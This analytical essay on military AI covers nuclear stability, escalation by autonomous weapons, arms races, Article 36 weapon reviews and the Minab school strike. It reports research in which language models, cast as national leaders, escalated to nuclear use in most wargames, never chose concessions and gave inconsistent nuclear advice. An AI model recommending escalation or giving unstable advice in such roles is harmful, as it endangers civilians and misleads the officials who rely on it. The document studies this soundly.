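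A state that lost confidence in its hidden missiles would probably turn to the other methods Ellison and colleagues list. Building more missiles contributes to an arms race. Delegating the authority to launch makes retaliation more certain but raises the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system, for this purpose. Accounts differ on how it functioned and whether it ever fully entered service. Horowitz reports that most describe a system that would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff.

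### Warnings and the time to check them

In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko falsely showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Oko did not use machine learning, but Horowitz uses the case to explain what might go wrong with a system that does. An army that trusted such software completely might remove the watch officers to save time, or keep them and find that they no longer question its warnings. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output.

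Warning of a nuclear missile attack is particularly difficult for machine learning because there are no records of real attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones. In November 1979, for example, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working American command computer, which then displayed a Soviet attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Only someone who looked beyond the sensor data could find the mistake.

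The rarity of attacks creates another problem, which better software reduces but does not remove. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. On a day when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. A leader who mistakes the 99 percent detection rate for a 99 percent chance of attack is past the 86 percent threshold at which striking first becomes attractive in the example without tracking. In a serious crisis, a leader could pass that threshold without making this mistake. If the leader already puts the chance of an attack that day at one in a hundred, the same alarm should raise that estimate to 99 percent, and the alarm may still be false.

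Several nuclear powers have promised to leave the decision to launch to humans. Lin points out that a country could keep such a promise even if a fully automated chain, starting with the sensors, gave its leader a single confident recommendation and no other information with which to judge it.

AI could also improve warning. Lin expects that it could resolve conflicting signals faster, which matters when missiles arrive in 10 to 30 minutes. If two radars disagree and software resolves in one minute what would take officers five, the leader gains four minutes to think or to telephone the other side. How much this helps depends on whether governments use the time to check the alarm or instead plan for a faster launch because they expect their rival to do the same.

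The benefits are clearer in the daily handling of nuclear weapons. AI can predict which part of a missile will fail so that technicians can replace it in time. It can search the large amount of information that the US armed forces collect on people who work with nuclear weapons and refer anything worrying to a human investigator. It can also check a person's identity at the door from the way they walk. Lin regards such uses as less risky if people have time to review the results, can tell whether they were right and can keep working when the software fails. Maintenance meets all three conditions, but judging whether a rival intends to attack doesn't reliably meet any of them.

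Trust in a new system also changes with experience. Horowitz expects militaries to overrate some AI at first, when they have seen demonstrations but few failures. Later they may distrust a system even after it has become more reliable than the people it assists. The same software could therefore be dangerous in one decade and helpful in the next. But Horowitz gives more weight to the condition of a country's nuclear forces. A government that fears losing its missiles in the first half hour has a strong reason to speed everything up, while one that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to take risks with automation, because it can wait until it knows whether an alarm is real.

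If AI made submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, it would also put pressure on their owners to automate warning and launch. A state can make errors in its warning software less dangerous without changing the software. Lin gives the example of removing missiles in silos, which are so vulnerable that their owner may want to launch them on warning. Kent's preference for forces that are safe every day without a special order supports the same approach.

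### Fighting faster than people can intervene

AI outside nuclear command systems could also start a war. Altmann and Sauer's (2017) argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* starts from the tactical advantage that an autonomous drone has over a remotely controlled one. The remotely controlled drone has to send its operator a picture and wait for an order, so it will tend to lose a fight between the two. Armies that expect to meet a capable opponent therefore have a reason to leave more decisions to software, even if they would rather not.

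Altmann and Sauer then imagine two swarms of autonomous weapons close together during a political crisis. Each side's software must react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, or that side may lose its swarm before it can respond. The sign may be a glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction. If one swarm fires, the other fires back, and the fighting may spread before any officer understands how it began. Neither army can rehearse the encounter, because neither has the other's software.

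Their evidence that algorithms can behave like this comes from markets. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers were using programs that set each seller's price based on the other's, and within weeks the programs had raised an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse of American share prices, and automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Rival armies have no common authority that can impose such rules on them, as traders on a stock exchange do. During the Cold War, people did the job of circuit breakers by checking each false alarm, which they had time to do because even the fastest missiles took minutes to arrive.

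Schelling's condition for a stable balance makes the argument more precise. The balance is stable if the two sides' reactions, multiplied together, stay below one. This applies if each swarm answers an attack with some multiple of the force used against it. If both respond with 80 percent of that force, the exchange started by an accidental shot soon dies out, whereas at 120 percent it keeps growing. A programmer can choose the lower setting, but a commander may fear losing the battle to an enemy who has chosen the higher one.

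The market cases show that such runaway interactions are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often armies would produce them, because trading programs interact millions of times a day and hostile swarms would rarely meet. A clash between drones would not become a nuclear war unless someone ordered the next step, and politicians have often ignored the loss of unmanned aircraft. The danger is greatest where the first few seconds of fighting can damage something a government cannot do without.

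Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could attack the missile launchers, antennas, sensors or air intakes of nuclear forces, and that autonomous vessels could threaten missile submarines. Even if an attacker had little confidence of disarming its enemy this way, the possibility would make both sides more nervous. Many command networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, explains that a state might disable such a network to win a conventional battle, and its enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Lin describes a similar risk with an AI system allowed to attack satellites. Even with no connection to nuclear command, the system could blind the satellites that an enemy needs to detect a nuclear launch.

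Swarms may also encourage deliberate attacks. They spare the attacker's soldiers, may be cheap, and are hard to stop when they arrive from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer think that none of these properties is new, but that together they reward whoever attacks first. Their argument does not cover wars in which only one side has autonomous weapons, such as a large army's war against insurgents, because there are not two sets of software that could escalate against each other. Autonomous weapons may still make it easier for such an army to start a war.

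### The fear of falling behind

Military AI could also weaken arms-race stability. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread quickly because autonomy depends largely on software, which others can copy or steal. Building nuclear weapons takes a large state programme, but any country that makes armed drones could add some autonomy to them. The number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

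American officials have openly described the pressure to compete in military AI. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, in which case the United States would have to decide how to compete. In 2021 a national commission on AI warned that the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. Klare found that four of the 756 pages in its report dealt with reducing the risk of unintended escalation.

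Officials do hold back in some areas. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Klare in 2019 that nobody favoured military AI more than he did, but that nuclear command and control made him pause. His caution suggests that the race will be slower in nuclear command than in drones, where a failure does less harm and the advantage of speed is easier to demonstrate.

A technology can drive an arms race even if it doesn't work. Even if the Chinese claim about submarines is a bluff, American planners have to consider it when they design the next submarine. Ellison and colleagues describe the corresponding danger in a crisis, when a state sees its rival investing in such technologies and concludes that the rival is preparing a first strike. Kent's index is of little use here because it compares two forces at one moment and doesn't track how one reacts to the other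 over the years.

### Crises played by language models

Some researchers have tried to observe how AI itself behaves in a crisis by asking large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to act as national leaders or their advisers. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the roles of rival governments whose choices ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences of each move. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the results: peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most produced a few cases of extreme violence or nuclear attack.

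In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) designed a longer and more detailed game for three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the two models led nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and a random accident sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

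At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

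The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. Neither government had voters, allies who might object or a population whose deaths counted in the score. In some scenarios, the models were told that their opportunity might not come again. Under these rules a nuclear strike could be a good move, and a human player who wanted to win might also have chosen it. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He does not present the results as a forecast of how governments would behave.

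*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, which leaves out the interaction between two sides but can be repeated far more often. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear power to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers put different countries in the same situation and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival. They gave every version to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

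Between 8 and 23 percent of the escalation answers involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2 percent for every model. The country seeking advice affected the answers more than the wording did. Across all models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when North Korea sought advice and 10 percent when the United States did. Some of that difference may reflect what the models have learned about real doctrines, since their answers often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

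GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's experiment but in less than 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. Part of the gap exists because a game offers many chances to use them. Games averaged about 16 turns, so a 2 percent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in roughly 28 percent of games. The rest must come from differences between the two designs, such as the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent who keeps applying pressure. A single rate of "nuclear use by AI" therefore means little without a description of the test.

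The benchmark's result on consistency is more relevant to real use. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once sees only one answer and has no sign that the next might be different. A model that switches between restraint and a nuclear threat is unreliable whether or not it is too aggressive.

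The models in these experiments are still very different from the systems that armed forces use. A military version would have its own instructions, access to secret documents and officers who discuss its output. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues expect or want a language model to decide on nuclear war. The benchmark's questions also left out common steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the team allowed models to reject all the options in a small sample, the models did so in 19 percent of the escalation answers. Only a comparison with people can show whether AI would make matters worse. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

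### Where the test works

Analysts can use Kent's index to assess military AI that changes what a first strike would destroy. This includes tracking software and autonomous weapons meant to attack missiles, submarines or command posts. Analysts need to know how many submarines the software finds, but not how the trained model reaches its conclusions, which engineers cannot explain. The software's owner can measure the number found in exercises, but a rival cannot and will probably assume a high figure to be safe. The index is most useful for showing how much the assumed figure matters, since the same technology lowered the index to 0.64 in one example and to 0.16 in another.

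The stability test is much less useful for autonomous forces that might escalate against each other. The index takes damage estimates as inputs and has no term for speed. Schelling's condition does describe the danger, but to apply it an analyst would have to know how strongly each side's software reacts. The software's owner may know this for simple rules, but only roughly for learned behaviour. Assessors can still reason, as Altmann and Sauer did, that the risk rises when such forces operate close together or near nuclear weapons, but they cannot say by how much.

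Decision-support systems and AI in nuclear warning mostly affect what leaders believe, and the index also has no term for misperception or misplaced trust in a machine. Experiments that test people and software together could measure some of what the index omits. Researchers could give the same simulated crisis to two groups of officers, one with the system and one without it, and plant a false warning in the data. They could then compare how often each group recommended force, how long it took to decide and whether it caught the error. The results would apply only to the version tested, so the army would have to repeat the experiment after every major update.

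## Legal review of new weapons and how far it reaches military AI

A weapon that does not change the balance between rivals may still be unlawful to use. States check for this through legal reviews, in which each state examines whether its own forces could use a new weapon, means or method of warfare within international law. Reviewers look at one system and its expected use, so unlike analysts of stability, they do not have to guess how a rival's software will react. But they must know a lot about their own side's software, which is hard when that software is AI.

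### From exploding bullets to Article 36

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded on contact with a hard surface and could blow up ammunition wagons. A version developed in 1867 also exploded on contact with soft targets, such as the human body. The Russian government did not want to use it or see others use it, so it invited other states to St Petersburg to agree on a ban. Their declaration of 1868 outlawed explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The signatories also reserved the right to reach a further understanding whenever someone drew up a precise proposal in response to future improvements in weaponry, to reconcile the needs of war with the laws of humanity.

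The international lawyer Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts the declaration as an early source of the duty to review weapons. If so, it was a loose source, because the clause anticipated joint decisions by governments and did not oblige any of them to examine its own inventions in the meantime.

In the 1970s, while preparing Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, governments again considered making joint decisions about new weapons. Their experts worried about lasers, microwaves, radiation and an automated battlefield on which soldiers would matter less and less. Some states proposed an international body to judge whether new weapons were lawful, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). In 1977, states instead adopted Article 36, which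 leaves each state to judge its own weapons. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

National review meant that governments did not have to reveal their secrets to foreigners. It also created a conflict of interest, because the ministry that wants a weapon usually employs the lawyers who assess it. The same conflict later undermined the American arms control impact statements.

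More than 170 states are party to the protocol, among them Russia, China, Britain and France. Yet in 2019 observers knew of fewer than 20 countries that conducted reviews, according to a count Buchan cites. Most governments keep their reviews secret, so the real number may be higher, but Buchan thinks many parties probably neglect the duty.

The United States and Israel are the only states outside the protocol known to review weapons, and both do so as a matter of policy. The American practice is older than Article 36, and the United States has stated that the article does not reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel told other governments in 2016 that reviews were the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not accept an obligation to conduct them. The lack of an obligation matters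 mainly because a government can change its policy without breaking any treaty and can decide for itself which systems the policy covers.

Some lawyers think these states still have a duty to review new weapons. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which binds nearly every state, requires governments to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2019 that a state can hardly do this without examining its new weapons. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but finds this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, which starts when a state first studies a weapon and covers all of international law. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, see one advantage in Common Article 1 over Article 36. It is not restricted to new weapons, means and methods, or to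 the period before fielding, so it suits software that fits none of these categories or changes after delivery.

### How a review proceeds

The protocol doesn't prescribe a review procedure. Some states have standing committees, while others leave reviews to a single official. Even a field commander with a legal adviser may conduct a review if they have the necessary expertise.

The reviewer first establishes whether the duty applies. A *weapon* is an instrument for carrying out attacks. Most states extend the term to weapon systems, including any sensor or software integral to the attack. Buchan gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome, where the whole system counts as the weapon because it detects an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land and launches an interceptor in one unbroken sequence. *Means* of warfare also include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects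 a force's ability to attack. A *method* is the general way forces use weapons, such as bombing from high altitude or sending drones in swarms.

The reviewer next checks whether the state has joined a treaty that bans this type of weapon. If it has, the review can end there. If not, the reviewer turns to general rules. A weapon must not be of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what its military purpose requires. Soldiers must also be able to aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The US Defense Department's law of war manual reduces these tests to three questions: whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category.

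Reviewers judge the normal or expected use of a weapon. Soldiers can murder prisoners with a rifle, but that does not make the rifle unlawful. For the same reason, reviewers rarely reject a weapon outright and more often approve it for some uses and exclude others. Buchan suggests that a reviewer could allow an autonomous incendiary weapon against empty buildings and vehicles but forbid its use against people, because burns can cause unnecessary suffering.

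Several of the most important rules depend on the situation at the time of an attack. *Distinction* requires forces to direct attacks only at military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precautions* are the feasible steps to verify a target and reduce civilian harm. A commander must apply these rules because a lawyer reviewing a design years earlier cannot know who will be standing beside a tank when it is attacked. The reviewer can still assess whether the weapon makes compliance harder and attach conditions, which the army then writes into its operating procedures and rules of engagement.

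Lawyers disagree about whether a reviewer may also reject a weapon on grounds of humanity. The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. If these were independent rules, a reviewer could reject an autonomous weapon on the ground that leaving the decision to kill to software offends public conscience. Buchan finds too little support for this reading in what states do, and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. On Buchan's reading, a moral objection to autonomous weapons has to become law in some other way before a reviewer can enforce it.

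### How states banned blinding lasers

Blinding lasers show how a moral objection can become law. By the 1980s several armies were developing lasers that could damage enemy sensors or eyes. Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross brought together lawyers, soldiers, laser specialists and eye doctors to study the likely injuries.

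In a 1988 legal review, US Army lawyers compared blinding by laser with the other wounds a soldier risks on a modern battlefield and concluded that it did not cause unnecessary suffering. States reached the opposite result in October 1995, when they added a protocol to the CCW that forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States had dropped its opposition shortly before. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale, but no army had used one on a large scale.

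The ban was narrow, which helped it succeed. It let armies keep their laser rangefinders and target markers, and it does not cover blinding as a side effect of lawful laser use, including use against optical equipment. The drafters also defined the forbidden injury precisely, as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes on a standard eye test, with no prospect of recovery.

The case is evidence against relying on national review alone. The American lawyers had carefully applied the existing rule on unnecessary suffering and approved the weapon, but the rule was vague enough to allow either answer. Only a joint decision by states settled the question. Since 1995, a reviewer in a state that has joined the protocol has needed only to establish what a laser is designed to do.

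A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to draft than the ban on blinding lasers. Blinding lasers cause a distinctive injury that a doctor can measure, but an explosive warhead causes the same wounds whether a soldier or a program chose the target, so the ban would have to refer to how the target was chosen.

### A loitering munition under review

An army might want to buy a loitering munition, a weapon that circles and dives like the Harpy. The Harpy looks for radar signals, but this weapon would use a camera and a neural network trained to recognise tanks and other armoured vehicles, and it would attack without human approval. The army's lawyers would need different evidence at each step of their review.

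| Step | What the reviewer must settle | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which components belong to the weapon, and what is new about it | Design documents, the exact software version, planned tactics |
| Specific bans | Whether a treaty the state has joined forbids this type | Materials and construction of the warhead |
| Unnecessary suffering | Whether the warhead injures people more than its task requires | Blast and fragment trials, medical data on wounds |
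| Aim and effects | Whether the munition attacks armoured vehicles and little else | Recognition trials among civilian and medical vehicles, in varied light, weather and terrain; blast radius |
| Conditions | Where, when and under what supervision the army may use it | Trial results for each setting, tests of the link for calling off an attack |

The early steps are routine. The network is part of the weapon because the munition cannot attack without it. Dutch and Swiss officials apply the same reasoning to a targeting sensor built into a missile. If the army plans to launch the munitions in swarms, that is a method of warfare and needs its own assessment. Treaties in force do not ban autonomous weapons as such, so the lawyers check the warhead. It must not, for instance, injure people mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, which another CCW protocol forbids. Whether the weapon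 would cause unnecessary suffering also depends on the warhead and hardly at all on the software.

The difficult step is deciding whether the munition can reliably attack the right targets. Suppose that in trials the network recognises 90 percent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. In a search area with 20 enemy armoured vehicles and 400 civilian vehicles, it would mark on average 18 armoured vehicles and 4 civilian ones. If the munition is equally likely to attack any vehicle it marks, the chance that it attacks a civilian one is 4 in 22, or 18 percent. Along a busy road with 5 armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, the same network would mark on average 4.5 armoured vehicles and 20 civilian ones, and the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle would rise to 82 percent.

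The reviewer therefore needs to know where the army will use the munition and what else will be there, as well as the error rate in the manufacturer's brochure. The trials also have to include cases that a network trained on the shape of armoured vehicles is likely to get wrong, above all armoured ambulances, which the law protects, and vehicles whose crews are surrendering. Deciding how many trials are enough is a separate problem, and it is hard for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully explain.

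The lawyers would probably approve the munition with conditions. They might restrict it to areas where there is no longer any civilian traffic, limit how long it may search, exclude fog and snow if the network had performed badly in them, and require an operator who can call off the dive. Buchan describes a comparable case, a robotic vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. In that case, the reviewer can give commanders a checklist of permitted conditions. If no workable condition would reduce the risk enough, the reviewer would have to refuse approval.

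### When old software becomes a new weapon

An approval of this kind can go out of date within days. At a symposium in May 2025, American military lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks to stop a targeting system from recognising them. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the exercise in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The obvious response is to retrain the software on pictures of tanks with tyres, and in a war like Ukraine's an army may want to do that in hours. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so the lawyers have to decide whether the retrained munition counts as new.

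Governments differ on when a weapon needs another legal review. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. US Army rules require a new review if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their working lives. Buchan considers continuous review unnecessary and would require a new review only after a material change. Under that test, altering defensive software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would require a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not.

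These rules are hard to apply to retraining because it may change what a weapon hits without changing its purpose. In the earlier search area, suppose the tyres cut the network's recognition of armoured vehicles from 90 percent to 30 percent. It now marks 6 armoured vehicles and still marks 4 civilian ones, so the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle rises from 18 to 40 percent, although the software has not changed. After engineers retrain it, the network again recognises 90 percent of armoured vehicles but now mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones, perhaps because farmers also carry tyres. It marks 18 armoured vehicles and 8 civilian ones, and the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle falls to 31 percent.

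The new version is worse than the one the lawyers approved but better than the one now in the field. A long review would leave the more dangerous version in use unless the army stopped using the munition altogether, while skipping reviews would let the risk rise far above the level the lawyers accepted. A rule based on the weapon's purpose accounts for neither problem. The army could instead run the same recognition trials after every update, adding the enemy's latest tricks, and call the lawyers back if the errors exceeded a limit set in the original approval. It would also need to repeat the trials when the enemy changed tactics, even without an update.

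McKee and Colclough want faster decisions. A central office currently reviews all US Army weapons, and they think it cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest that the office approve a basic system and let legal staff in the theatre of war review modifications, or that lawyers with smaller units make a preliminary assessment. Buchan doubts that AI should be left to lawyers in the field, who may lack the technical knowledge and have no engineers to consult. Both points seem right. A lawyer near the front could compare new trial results with a fixed limit, but would rarely be able to set that limit or design the trials.

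Systems that continue to learn after delivery make the problem worse, because two munitions approved together may behave differently a month later. A reviewer can approve only a frozen version and treat every later change as an update. This gives up some of the advantage of learning, and it works only if the army can tell which version each munition is running.

### What the manufacturer knows

The army may lack the information it needs for any of these checks. The company that built the munition chose the training pictures, ran most of the trials and knows where the network failed. The company may refuse to share these details to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. Goussac and Liivoja add that the government's own secrecy rules and a shortage of technical staff can also keep information from reviewers.

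A buyer cannot lawfully rely on the seller's opinion or on another country's review. Britain, for example, conducts its own review of equipment that a foreign army already uses. A buyer can test a conventional shell by firing a sample and measuring the fragments. Sample tests of the munition's software are much less informative, because a few hundred trial flights cover only a small part of what the camera may see in a war, and the best clue to where the software will fail is which pictures are missing from its training data.

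The army should demand that information before signing the contract, while the company still wants the sale. It could insist on the trial results, a description of the training data and notice of every change. Notice matters more and more because companies often deliver military AI as a service that they keep updating. Without it, the lawyers could keep relying on their approval of a system that the company has since changed.

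If neither the company nor the army's engineers can show that a system is predictable and secure, Buchan says the reviewer should impose strict limits, such as defensive use only or direct human control at all times. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapon. A reviewer inside a defence ministry may find it hard to insist on that proof during a war.

### Software that only recommends

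Much military AI never undergoes Article 36 review. The duty to review covers autonomous munitions and clearly excludes a program that predicts when a lorry needs a new gearbox. Whether it covers decision-support systems is disputed.

Buchan argues that many military AI systems are means of warfare and cites three Israeli systems from the war in Gaza. Lavender combines data to mark people suspected of belonging to armed groups. Where's Daddy? tracks such people to their homes. Gospel marks buildings and other structures. Human analysts check the output of each system, and officers decide on the attack. Buchan still considers all three subject to legal review because they help identify targets and so directly affect Israel's ability to attack. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify.

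American practice makes it harder to apply legal review to targeting software. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods of warfare in general. A US Army definition from 1979 limits a weapon system to components that directly cause injury or damage, which targeting software doesn't do. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are broader and also require information systems to comply with the law of armed conflict. American lawyers therefore have grounds for examining such software, but the three questions in their weapons manual are of little help, because recommending a target doesn't wound anyone, no treaty bans it, and whether the resulting attack is indiscriminate depends partly on the officer who acts on the recommendation.

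Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons law, has proposed a test that doesn't depend on the definitions. The reviewer lists what a system does and asks whether international law regulates any of those functions. A targeting program would need a review because the law regulates the choice of targets, whatever the program is called. The relevant rules may go well beyond humanitarian law. A program used to monitor a whole city may affect the right to privacy, and one used to advise leaders on whether an attack is coming may involve the law of self-defence. This approach also works better for general-purpose software, which one office may use to summarise repair records and another to rank targets.

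The result would differ from a weapon review. Where's Daddy? encourages attacks on homes, where families are likely to be present. Buchan therefore thinks its reviewers should warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful damage estimate before each attack, and tell commanders to consider using a smaller bomb or waiting until fewer civilians are present. To find out whether these conditions work, reviewers would have to test officers and software together, as with AI advice in a crisis.

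### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN-appointed investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media had reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. By 11 March, American military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

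The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had its own website.

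An American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their computer systems were not connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this finding to the Los Angeles Times. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging account from CNN, whose sources said senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. An official quoted by KEYT described failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

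AI's role in the school strike is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model, and The Decoder reports that the combined system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of this establishes that it suggested the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school. The military's findings reached US Central Command in April, but in October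 the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

A legal review of the missile would not have prevented the strike. Investigators identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, an accurate cruise missile that flies to the coordinates its crew enters. It can be aimed at a military target, and an error in the coordinates is not a defect in the weapon.

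A review of the targeting system could have found more, whether or not AI chose this target. A lawyer and an engineer could have asked how old the records were, whether the screen showed the date of the last check, and whether corrections by analysts in other offices reached the system. They could have entered a few sites known to have changed and checked whether the system flagged the changes or its users noticed them. Such a test could reveal a flaw like the broken connection reported by the Los Angeles Times in peacetime. The reviewers could then have made approval conditional on connecting the databases and blocking any target that nobody had checked recently.

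The scale of the campaign made such conditions more important. If one record in 200 were out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five errors. An army that picks ten targets a day by hand would meet about one every 20 days and have more time to catch it. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, but an analyst still needs time to go through recent pictures of a site. A reviewer who examined only the software's accuracy might miss this effect of speed and scale.

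Conditions work only if commanders respect them. If CNN's sources are right, officials had already been warned that the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway. A written condition would have been one more warning, and only a technical block would have forced someone to act. Human Rights Watch treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which those who plan and order attacks have a duty to take. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further and argues that the failure was so obvious that planners could hardly deny accepting the risk. Neither argument depends on whether AI was involved. A legal review before a weapon is fielded can reduce such errors, but it can't replace the check before each strike.

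### The case for something more than national reviews

Some governments and military lawyers think that existing law and national reviews are enough if states carry them out properly. Israel appeared to lean toward this view in its 2016 statement. McKee and Colclough likewise consider the American system sound, and think it already exceeds what the law requires and mainly needs to become faster. A good argument for this view is that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented, while a new treaty tied to today's technology could become as outdated as the list of components in the ABM Treaty. If more than 150 parties to the protocol are not known to conduct reviews, persuading them to start might also achieve more than a new rule.

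Goussac and Liivoja call reviews "essential but insufficient". In their view, better procedures can partly address the problems posed by updates, unreliable software and missing company data. But a review only applies existing law, so it cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI should be prohibited. A national procedure also does not reconcile different countries' interpretations of the law.

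No rule of humanitarian law states whether the loitering munition's 18 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle is acceptable. One country's reviewer might approve it for the whole search area because a human gunner in the same conditions would do no better. Another country's reviewer might insist that an operator confirm every target. Both could be competent and honest, yet their countries' soldiers would fight under different limits. The American lawyers of 1988 and the treaty negotiators of 1995 disagreed about lasers in much the same way. States have discussed such limits in Geneva for years, and those that believe current law already requires human judgement over each attack have less reason to want a new treaty.

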